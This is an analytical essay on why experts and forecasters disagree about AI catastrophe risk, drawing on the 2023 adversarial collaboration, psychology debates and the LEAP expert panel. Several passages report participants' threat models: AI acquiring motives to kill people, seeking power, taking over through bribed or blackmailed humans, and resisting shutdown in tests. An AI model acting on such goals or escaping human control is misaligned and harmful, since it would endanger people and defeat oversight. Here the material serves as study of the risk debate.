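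In spring 2023, the median chance of a yes was 1% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned participants. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so both sides should probably give higher figures today, which would weaken the case for expecting them to converge. If Blake and Yael kept the same estimates for after a yes and after a no, but now agreed that a yes was more than about 32% likely, they should expect to be further apart when the question closes than they were in 2023.

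## What the two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed about

The two sides agreed about a lot despite their different risk estimates. All 22 participants completed a survey on where AI might lead in the long run, which defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that such AI would be developed by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. So the sceptics' lower risk estimates didn't come from thinking it impossible or centuries away.

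Rosenberg and colleagues had four hypotheses about the gap between the two sides. There was little support for two of them: that the sides had failed to understand each other, and that they expected different things to happen by 2030. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, told Rodriguez and Harris that there was significant evidence for the other two: that the sides have different long-term expectations about AI, and that they have different worldviews, which affect far more than their opinions of AI.

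### A thousand years of risk

Participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one of six bad outcomes. Three were forms of extinction, and a fourth was a fall in the population of more than half. The other two were futures in which people survive but are miserable, with life satisfaction in the median country below 4 out of 10 (it was 5.7 in 2020–2022). These are the median answers:

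| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole, and the sceptics' don't.)

The two sides nearly agreed on the total danger over the whole period, but the concerned participants expected almost all of it before 2100. Karger therefore described the dispute as largely about timing. The sceptics spread the danger more evenly, though they too thought some centuries riskier than others. Their figures work out at about 10% per century before 2100, 12% in the next century and 2.4% per century after that.

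The near-agreement on 30% and 40% is less impressive once we look at which bad outcomes each side had in mind. The survey included a breakdown for the period up to 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
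| The population more than halves | 1% | 5% |
| People are miserable because others misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
| People are miserable without anyone intending it | 2.5% | 1% |
| Life is middling (4 to 8 out of 10) | 25.5% | 10% |
| Life is very good (above 8 out of 10) | 13.5% | 38% |
| People develop powerful AI but don't use it widely | 20.4% | 4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 10% | 12% |

Adding up the medians for the six bad outcomes shows roughly how much weight each group gave to each outcome. Extinction makes up about two thirds of the total for the concerned participants and less than 1% for the sceptics, who were mostly worried about misery.

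There is no such breakdown after 2100. The sceptics may have thought extinction was likely to come later, as Karger's interpretation suggests. Or they may have expected AI to make life wretched at some point in the next thousand years without killing everyone, in which case the sides disagree about how bad things will get as well as when. Blake, one of the sceptics, offers some support for Karger, having mentioned giving a 4% chance of extinction by 2200 on another forecasting platform. That is about twenty times Blake's estimate for AI catastrophe by 2100, although the 4% may have covered other causes.

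### From powerful AI to AI in charge

The date the two sides disagreed about most was when AI would replace people as the main influence on the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 on the concerned side and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

The sceptics expected powerful AI this century but human control for another three and a half centuries. To find out why, the researchers looked through the sceptics' written explanations and called three of them. One reason was that the last few per cent of tasks might be the hardest, as they have been for self-driving cars. Another was that power over the physical world requires physical skill, which machines have acquired more slowly than mental skill. Some sceptics also thought that people might choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too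 expensive.

The concerned participants expected AI to speed up its own development soon after reaching human level. They also doubted AI would need robots, since it could act through computer systems or through people it had bribed or blackmailed.

The two sides also disagreed in their forecasts of economic growth. The concerned participants gave a median probability of 43% to a year of explosive growth (more than 15%) by 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. The lowest probability from a concerned participant (15%) was higher than the highest from a sceptic (11.2%).

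Agreeing about growth would not have settled the argument about risk. Ten participants would have been more worried if such growth occurred, eight less worried and four unmoved, and the concerned side was split six to five. Stella, a concerned participant, put the risk at 1% with explosive growth and about 20% without it. The question counted only production under human control, so Stella reasoned that growth on this scale would show that people had learned to control very capable AI. Vincent, also concerned, put the risk at 60% with the growth and 14% without it, reasoning that an AI able to transform the economy could probably also destroy the world.

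### Motive, means and defence

Most of the concerned participants thought that a very capable AI would probably acquire goals that gave it a reason to kill people, since people use resources and might interfere with almost any plan. The sceptics accepted that this could happen but saw no good reason to think it likely. They argued that only a small share of possible goals require anyone's death, that violence is costly and risky, and that an AI trained on human writing would pick up human values. Blake pointed out that people don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Gus, a sceptic, put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%.

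One technical exchange was about whether an AI with limited goals would seek power. Eve, a sceptic, cited an engineer's reply to the well-known story of an AI that turns the whole planet into paper clips. The engineer argued that developers would in practice tell a factory's AI to make plenty of paper clips within a limited time and budget, so it would gain nothing by conquering the world. It might steal or ignore safety rules, the engineer said, but that wouldn't end humanity. Wesley, a concerned participant, replied with a mathematical result that many kinds of AI with limited goals still have reason to seek power. Wesley also thought the same kind of reasoning that leads a weak AI to steal would lead a very strong one to take over.

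The sides also disagreed about how hard it is to kill everybody. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, around ten times their estimate for an existential catastrophe. The concerned participants' median was 32%, not much higher than their estimate for an existential catastrophe, because they thought that an AI able to kill most people could probably kill the rest. This disagreement explains part of the gap between the two sides' estimates for an existential catastrophe, but the concerned side's median for the deaths of more than 60% of humanity was still 32 times the sceptics'.

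Claire, a sceptic, mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian Arctic town reachable only by air or sea, as a place likely to survive. Pascal, from the concerned side, asked whether it would matter if an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint, another sceptic, said it would, and Claire also thought Pascal had a point. The two sides had found a question they both considered relevant, but no event before 2030 is likely to settle it.

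The sceptics expected governments and companies to test AI heavily and to react strongly when it did harm. James compared humanity's reaction to an immune system and noted the paradox that AI may become safer the more people worry about it. The concerned participants replied that efforts to contain nuclear weapons and climate change had been inadequate, that regulation usually comes after the first accidents, and that competition rewards haste.

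Like the podcast guests whose arguments Truong and colleagues analysed, the participants argued mostly about what would happen and hardly at all about what would be good. General attitudes could still have influenced their expectations, particularly about defence, but the relevant attitude there is trust in institutions. A person who distrusts technology but has great faith in regulators could give a very low risk estimate.

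### Slow change and supplanted species

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the two sides started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants thought first of what happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether it is more extraordinary to claim that AI will wipe out humans, who have existed for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans will survive alongside something more intelligent than they are.

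Teshi, a concerned participant, thought that the two starting points lead people to estimate the risk differently. In Teshi's view, sceptics list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list everything that must go right for it to survive.

Suppose a sceptic lists five things that must all go wrong and gives each a 25% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The risk is 0.25 to the fifth power, or about 0.1%. A concerned person lists three things that must all go right and gives each a 90% chance. The chance of survival is 0.9 cubed, or 73%, which leaves a risk of 27%. The example is invented, but its results are close to the two sides' real starting estimates of 0.1% and 25%, and none of the individual steps looks unreasonable. Much of the gap could come from whether a person lists what must go wrong or what must go right.

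A recorded call between Blake and Wesley shows the same difference. Blake distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future because "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Elsewhere Blake cited the failed predictions of a population explosion and of computer chaos in the year 2000. Wesley agreed that the future was hard to predict but couldn't see why this was reassuring ("Why does the complexity save you?"), since a world full of surprises will have some bad ones.

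Blake also conceded that existing safeguards didn't look sufficient and that better ones might not arrive in time. Wesley couldn't see how this was consistent with a risk estimate of one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake said this might be fair. Wesley thought most of their disagreements couldn't be resolved by forecasts.

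The assumption of slow change is a forecast. Like the argument from extinct species, it rests on the rule that one should start with how similar cases have turned out. The two sides disagree about which cases are similar. Facts can affect that judgement, as they did for the concerned participant who became less worried after learning more about extinct human species. Since 2023, the assumption of slow change has been a poor guide to AI's abilities but a better guide to employment and economic output.

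Distrust of theoretical arguments is a general rule about evidence, so a person who holds it should also be suspicious of a ten-step argument in economics. Experience may explain why people adopt the rule. Gus traced it to discussing thought experiments at college. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who earn their reputations on short-range questions, where expecting little change is often wise. If they learned the rule from forecasting, then profession predicts risk estimates partly because people learn from their work what to count as evidence.

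None of this requires liking or disliking technology. Some sceptics even cited doubts about technology among their reasons. Ash considered many of the scenarios implausible without enormous advances in robotics, perhaps from being "too aware of the foibles of machines".

### Were the sceptics techno-optimists?

The median sceptic gave a 13.5% chance of a very good future with powerful AI by 2100, compared with 38% among the concerned. If the sceptics had given low estimates of AI risk because they expect technology to do good, they should have been the more hopeful side.

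This difference arises partly because the sceptics thought people might not use powerful AI widely, so it helps to consider only futures in which people do and it doesn't kill at least half of them. Judging from the medians, the concerned participants gave about a 75% chance that life in such a future would be very good. The sceptics gave about 30%, and thought a middling life more likely. They also gave higher probabilities to both kinds of misery. The typical sceptic seems to have expected AI to change life less, for better or worse.

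The sides overlapped, and at least a quarter of the sceptics who answered put the chance of the very good future at 38% or more. Some of them may well have been techno-optimists. Dean, for example, suggested that power-seeking and wide-ranging goals would be good qualities in a general AI because they would contribute to its "liveliness and sentience". But Dean put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 1%, roughly ten times the sceptics' median.

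Several sceptics also objected to the idea that they were unconcerned. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," wrote Gus, whose own estimate was 0.5%. Blake, who put the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity at 1.5%, argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of such a disaster exactly as they would to a 25% chance. These remarks don't rule out techno-optimism, since a techno-optimist could also think extinction is bad enough to be worth preventing even if it is unlikely. They are better evidence that someone can give a low estimate without wanting to build AI faster.

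The probabilities are the stronger evidence against the techno-optimist explanation, but they measure hopes for AI rather than for technology in general, as participants didn't answer a questionnaire about nuclear power or genetic engineering. The organisers also chose people for their risk estimates and their ability to discuss them, so some sceptics outside the group may be more enthusiastic than those in it.

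### Whose minds would have to change

For the typical participant on each side, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was about the opinions of people like themselves. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1% if superforecasters became much more worried, and the median concerned participant's would fall from 25% to 6% if leading alignment researchers halved their estimates.

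Each side gave less weight to the other side's experts. The typical concerned participant would have given a change of mind among superforecasters about a fifth as much weight as one among alignment researchers. The typical sceptic would have given no weight to a change of mind among alignment researchers, and at least six of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't have adjusted their estimates in response.

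The answer to the question about alignment researchers was therefore likely to widen the gap between the two sides. Both sides thought it much more likely that the researchers would not halve their estimates, in which case the concerned participants would become more worried and the typical sceptic's view would not change. If the researchers did halve their estimates, the concerned participants would move towards the sceptics.

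This may reflect group identity, with people adopting whatever view is normal in their circle. But they might also treat their peers' opinions as information. If people whose reasoning you trust have all become frightened by 2030, something frightening has probably happened, even if you can't yet say what. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely but leave it to future research to distinguish the two.

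The participants' comments mostly fit the second explanation. Gus said that the alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and that any reaction to their changing their minds would depend on why they had done so. Another sceptic doubled a very low estimate simply because most other people's were higher, and cited the wisdom of crowds. This sceptic was in a sense deferring, but to everyone rather than to a faction, and averaging many people's guesses often improves accuracy.

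The comparison is also a little unfair to the sceptics. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% learns that some researchers have lowered their estimate from 20% to 10%. Their estimate is still a hundred times higher than the sceptic's, so the news gives the sceptic little reason to change their own, however much they respect the researchers. It would have been more revealing to ask how sceptics would react if alignment researchers became *more* worried.

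Even if participants treated opinions as information, their group still influenced them, because they had to decide whose reasoning to trust and mostly trusted their own side's. An experiment could distinguish deference from treating opinions as information by telling everyone about a new discovery, then telling only half of them how their peers had reacted to it. If the peers' reaction still made a large difference to people who fully understood the discovery, deference would be the better explanation.

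### Causes the study did not measure

Rosenberg and colleagues ask, given the lack of convergence, how far explicit arguments determine people's beliefs about AI risk. As alternatives, they suggest worldviews that are hard to put into words and "potentially non-epistemic factors", which are causes of a belief that aren't evidence for it, such as wanting it to be true. They also mention professional training, personality, social incentives and knowledge of AI as possible causes of the two sides' different reasoning, but they didn't measure any of these.

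They also argue that if the sides disagreed only about facts, learning new facts should have changed people's minds. But they acknowledge that participants learned few new facts about the future of AI during two months of discussion. So participants' views changed about as little as we would expect whether the disagreement was about facts or about something deeper.

The researchers noticed some possible signs of personality differences between the two sides. The sceptics tended to spend longer on each question, meet deadlines more often and write more emails, which might mean that they were more conscientious. Early readers of the study guessed that the concerned side was higher in openness, as a reader of the tournament's results had. But the sceptics may have written more emails and met more deadlines because the superforecasters among them were used to this kind of work, while many of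 the concerned participants may have been fitting it around jobs in AI research.

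## Other tests of whether structured debate changes minds

The opponents in the 2023 study barely changed each other's minds. The record from psychology suggests that most scientists who work with their opponents also change their minds only a little, which weakens the 2023 result as evidence of deep-seated attitudes. Psychologists could also run an experiment on the point in dispute, an advantage that people arguing about AI catastrophe lack.

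### Linda the bank teller

Much of the procedure comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recalled an early attempt with his wife, Anne Treisman, to study an effect in visual perception. They designed many experiments, and most of them worked, but they disagreed about the role of attention.

In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) turned the idea into a set of rules. Their own dispute was about the conjunction fallacy, which also appeared in AI researchers' answers about loss of control. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. People who estimated how many women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists" gave higher numbers than people who estimated how many were bank tellers, although every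 feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Ralph Hertwig suspected that some readers took the phrase to mean everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He expected the mistake to disappear if the wording was "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman expected it to survive. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. These are the average estimates for 100 people like Linda:

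| Experiment | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (one other category to judge) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig (no other category) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman (five other categories) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first and third experiments favoured Kahneman, and the second favoured Hertwig. Kahneman called the second result a complete surprise, then suggested that people think more analytically when they have only one category to judge. Hertwig replied that the extra categories had distorted the answers in the other two experiments. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that the mistake disappears under some conditions, but they still disagreed about the theory. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*,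 an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2021 repeat. It found the mistake again with Linda but not with a second story from the original experiments, and it found no support for Hertwig's explanation.

Mellers and colleagues advised future opponents to agree in advance which results would change their minds at least somewhat, and to tell the arbiter how they would interpret results they didn't expect. They also advised letting each side propose one more experiment after seeing the first results. They counted surprising findings and new hypotheses as success, even if the opponents still disagreed. The 2023 AI study did reasonably well by that standard, because it produced a ranked list of cruxes.

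(They had presented the method as new. In an *Erratum* four months later they apologised to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had done much the same in 1988 to resolve a dispute about goal-setting.)

### What the collaborators reported

Kahneman later concluded that "People don't change their minds," and the published lecture uses this as its heading. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked scientists who had tried adversarial collaboration whether they had changed their minds. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. Ten (about 34%) reported a change of belief, seven (24%) reported none, and twelve (41%) gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated.

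Many of the complicated answers described a partial change. One scientist said the studies had shown when their own intuition held and when their opponent's did. An arbiter who had overseen several projects said, "I don't think I have seen anybody entirely change their mind", but added that the results hadn't justified a complete change.

These percentages are a rough guide at best. Everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one, so the survey missed people who had quarrelled and given up. Some of the 29 answers came from people on the same project. Isch and colleagues asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so a respondent could say yes when only the opponent had. The answers also relied on memory, since nobody had recorded the scientists' beliefs beforehand.

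There are signs that memory flattered people. No respondent said that the results had favoured the other side, while five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. It is possible that only the winners replied, but it seems more likely that both sides of some projects thought they had won. (Tetlock and Clark are advocates of the method and belonged to one of the teams on the contact list, though the answers they published are hardly an advertisement for its power to convert anyone.)

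The participants in the 2023 AI study don't look unusually stubborn compared with these scientists. Fifteen of the 22 changed their estimates, not counting a corrected typing error. Most of the changes were small, but the scientists' changes may have been small too.

### A dispute with an agreed test

In one project on the list, opponents were able to test their claims. Political psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, whether both are equally rigid, or whether people at the two extremes are the rigid ones. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right...* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) included supporters of all three views.

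The team began by listing 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity. Each member rated every measure for quality and bias, and the team kept the only one they all accepted, which was how far people change their minds when they see evidence. The team then tested 26 pairs of opposing political claims on about 2,000 people to find pairs that didn't favour either side.

In two studies by Bowes and colleagues, a total of 6,181 American adults rated the accuracy of several claims from 0 to 100, read evidence for each claim and rated it again. One person might see the claim that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, and another the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors. The researchers preregistered their plans for both studies before analysing the results, and a moderator with no published stake in the argument did the analysis.

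In the first study, liberals moved 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives moved 17.7. Political group explained only about 0.3% of the variance in movement. The difference was similarly small in the second study. More extreme people moved slightly less. About a quarter of the variance came from differences between people that persisted across claims, so some people seem to change their minds more readily than others, but their politics barely predicts which people they are.

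All the members accepted these numbers but disagreed about which theory they supported. Supporters of the first view could point out that the small differences nearly always ran in the direction they expected, and supporters of the second that the differences were close to zero. Both readings were possible because the team had deliberately not fixed in advance how large a difference would count. Even so, the disagreement is much narrower than it was, since nobody on the team can now claim that politics makes a large difference on this measure.

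Opponents sometimes reach more agreement. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute between two camps about how people judge the share of minority faces in a display. Both camps knew that people overestimate it, but they disagreed about whether people overestimate it more when the same group is also a minority where they live. Language models organised the arguments and drafted possible experiments, which the researchers refined. The two experiments showed that people do overestimate it more in that case, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged once they had seen the results. The team didn't compare this procedure with one that left out the language models, so the models may not have caused the convergence. A clear answer to a narrow question is probably enough to explain it.

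### Why long-run AI risk has no such test

Researchers have only one world to observe, and the event in dispute would happen in it at most once, so they can't count how often worlds with advanced AI survive.

Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe wouldn't settle much. The typical sceptic in the 2023 study put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, and the typical concerned participant put it at 25%. Their forecasts therefore imply a 99.9% and a 75% chance of a safe century, so a safe century would favour the sceptic's forecast by only about 1.3 to 1. An observer who began evenly split between the two forecasts would end up 57% confident in the sceptic's. A catastrophe would favour the concerned participant's forecast by 250 to 1, but it might leave no one alive to compare them.

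Researchers can run experiments on parts of the problem, such as whether a model resists shutdown in a test, but it is hard to get opponents to agree on what the result would mean for the long run. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe this difficulty in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on how far AI could automate AI research. Some participants expected rapid progress to superintelligence, and others expected a plateau. Toner and colleagues found that both groups could explain away contrary evidence as temporary.

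For example, AI models were then bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected a plateau took this as a sign that the models had limited general intelligence. Those who expected rapid progress blamed the software that connected the models to the computer, and thought the problem would disappear once that software improved.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the workshop discussed, shows how the same observation can fit both views. Suppose AI does 90% of the work of AI research instantly, while people do the remaining 10% at their old speed. Research then goes ten times as fast, but it can't speed up further until something changes in that last 10%. One observer sees the tenfold acceleration and expects AI to do the rest of the work too. Another concludes that AI has done the easy part and will soon stall. Measuring the acceleration more precisely wouldn't settle their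 disagreement, because they already agree on how large it is.

Kahneman and Hertwig explained away unwelcome results too. But Kahneman's explanation implied a new prediction that anyone could test on a few hundred students, and Mellers and colleagues paid the students in their second experiment a dollar each. The explanations at the workshop also imply predictions, but some can't be tested until AI has either automated the last part of the research or failed to for a long time. Toner and colleagues still recommend collecting better evidence, including on how quickly AI moves from writing code to proposing experiments and then to setting the direction of research.

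### An evening at Harvard

People can change their estimates of AI risk quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the largest shift of any study described here. At the event, on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

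About 180 people attended. Kestin and Soares could match the before-and-after survey answers of 89 of them. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

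People who already knew the arguments moved least. The correlation between familiarity and the change in a person's estimate was −0.38. On average, estimates rose by 12 points among people who already knew a little about the subject, 10 among those who knew a moderate amount and 3 among those who knew a great deal. They fell by 4 among the ten self-described experts, entirely because of two people. This may help explain why the participants in the 2023 study, who already knew the debate well, moved so little.

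(Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only *after* the event. Someone whom the talk had shaken might have remembered knowing less than they really did, which would exaggerate the correlation.)

Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the rise was due to the arguments. People who answer the same question again an hour after a persuasive speech may also shift their answers towards the speaker's view, even in an anonymous poll. The audience was self-selected, and half of it is missing from the matched results. The question also told people to assume that AI companies would go "largely unimpeded", so the estimates may be higher than they would be for a world in which governments intervene.

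Even if the arguments caused the whole rise, that would not show that debate brings opponents together. Suppose one audience member starts at 10% and another at 60%, and the talk raises both estimates by 6 points. The average goes up, but the two people are still 50 points apart. To test for convergence, we would need to compare the spread of answers before and after the talk, or follow those who started low separately from those who started high.

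Newcomers in the audience started with much the same estimates as people who knew the subject well but finished with higher ones, which produced a correlation of −0.25 between familiarity and estimated risk. A talk by a persuasive sceptic might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction. No published study appears to have tried this with a similar audience, and it would be an easy way to separate the strength of the case from people's readiness to agree with whoever is speaking.

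### Opponents who wrote a statement together

No adversarial collaboration since 2023 seems to have measured opponents' estimates of AI catastrophe before and after they worked together. The closest is a joint statement by two groups that had each published a widely read essay in April 2025. *AI 2027* described AI automating AI research and soon becoming superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

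*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* appeared in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote for the side that expects gradual change, and Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen for the other. The idea came from the July 2025 workshop on automating AI research, where Kapoor, Larsen and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a list of what they agreed on, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

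The statement has 11 points. Among other things, both sides agreed that:

- AI would probably match or beat human experts on most existing tests within a few years, but might still fail at simple jobs such as booking a flight in 2029.
- AI that can do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029.
- Nobody has solved the alignment problem, and current AI should not control critical systems.
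- AI companies should be open about their safety measures and let independent auditors check them.
- A rapid, secret improvement in AI's abilities would be dangerous.

This resembles the 2022 tournament, in which the most and least worried participants made similar short-range forecasts. But the statement gives no probabilities of catastrophe, so it can't show whether anybody's risk estimate moved. It does say that the three *AI 2027* authors had moved their median forecasts for AI that can do nearly everything, one from 2028 to 2030, another from 2031 to 2035, and the third from 2031 to 2033. They attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, and didn't mention their opponents.

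The most useful agreement may be that Kapoor and Narayanan accepted their theory would have failed if such an AI were built and widely used within ten years. They don't expect this, because they think AI can reach that level only through long experience in the real world. Still, they named a result that would count against their theory, as Mellers and colleagues had recommended.

Kapoor and Narayanan also disagreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen about control. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that people could manage AI by other means even if alignment remained unsolved, while the other three expected those means to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman. This is close to the disagreement that Truong and colleagues found underlying the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy.

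Opponents can also agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks doubtful, since in March 2026 Kestin and Soares cited new AI contributions to theoretical physics.

By July 2026, Kokotajlo and Larsen were campaigning for a policy that makes sense only if their side is right about the future. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they and four co-authors proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Kapoor and Narayanan shared the demand for openness, but not the premise that superintelligence is coming and that people can only delay it.

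## The expert panel of 2025 and 2026, by profession and over time

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen moved their predicted dates later because of events and a better forecasting model, apparently without being influenced by their opponents. Testing whether other experts also change their minds without a debate requires asking the same people the same questions repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute began doing this in June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys the panel about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years.

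*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel in November 2025 and reported the results of its first three surveys, or "waves". By then 339 experts had completed at least one: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

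### Who joined

The institute invited the kind of experts a government might consult, such as highly cited computer scientists and economists, developers of leading AI models and think-tank researchers. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents, while people with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents.

Murphy and colleagues reweighted these groups to match the invitation list, and their main results hardly changed. Effective altruists could still forecast differently from everyone else, because reweighting only cut their share from 28% to 12%. If their forecasts had averaged 20 points higher than other people's, the overall average would have fallen by only about 3 points. The label "effective altruist" covers anyone whose employer has received money from the movement and anyone who works mainly on AI safety or existential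 risk, so it combines group identity with profession.

### Small differences between professions

In the panel's first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the four professions were small and rarely statistically significant. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. These results give little support to the common belief that economists doubt AI will change much and that people who work for AI companies are too enthusiastic about it.

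With about 70 people in each profession, a comparison of two professions would detect a gap of roughly half a standard deviation four times out of five. A gap of that size between two equal groups explains about 5% of the variance. These comparisons could therefore have missed some modest differences, but probably not a large one that appeared on many questions.

Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, but where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. The public generally expected less progress. For example, the median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%.

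Experts can agree and still be wrong. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on a set of hard programming problems, and the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. (A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15.)

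### Disagreement and uncertainty

The experts disagreed widely, which the panel's medians don't show. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%.

When a question is about a quantity, such as a share of work hours, panel members give a central forecast and a range. The range shows how unsure each person is, which most surveys of AI risk don't record. Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers and combined these into one pooled distribution. The variance of the pooled distribution has two parts:

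Total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

The first part is each expert's own uncertainty, and the second is disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The first part, the average of their variances, is 100. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the second part, the variance of the means, is also 100, and disagreement makes up half of the total. If both experts were more certain, with standard deviations of 5 points, the first part would fall to 25 and disagreement would make up 80% of the total.

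Across all the questions of this type, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. For work hours in 2030, the pooled standard deviation was 22 points, and disagreement accounted for 47% of the variation. A typical expert's own standard deviation was therefore about 16 points, and the standard deviation of the experts' means was about 15. Disagreement accounted for only 35% on the same question about 2025, so experts disagreed more about 2030, relative to their own uncertainty.

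Profession or temperament can explain only the disagreement between experts, which is about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty. If profession explained 5% of the variance in experts' central forecasts, it would therefore explain about 2.5% of the total variation. The even split also means that a typical expert gives a fair amount of probability to outcomes that their colleagues consider most likely, which people in two entrenched camps would not do.

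The 51% doesn't include forecasts of catastrophe, but the same formula works for an event that either happens or doesn't. If the average stated probability is *m*, the total variance is *m*(1 − *m*), and disagreement is the variance of the stated probabilities. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' answers about extinction or disempowerment had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points. The total is then 0.136, of which disagreement makes up 0.053, or 39%. By this measure researchers disagreed about extinction no more than the panel disagrees about ordinary forecasts. (The measure takes little notice of the difference between 0.1% and 1%, though, and some of the fiercest arguments are about exactly that.)

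### A question about other people's answers

One of the panel's most quoted results was misreported. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the original report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

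Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal explained the problem more fully in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Forecasting what share of people will vote for an outcome is different from estimating the probability that it will happen. Suppose you expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. If you think rapid progress has a 23% chance, your best forecast of the vote is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36%. Under the same assumptions, an answer of 23% would mean you thought rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

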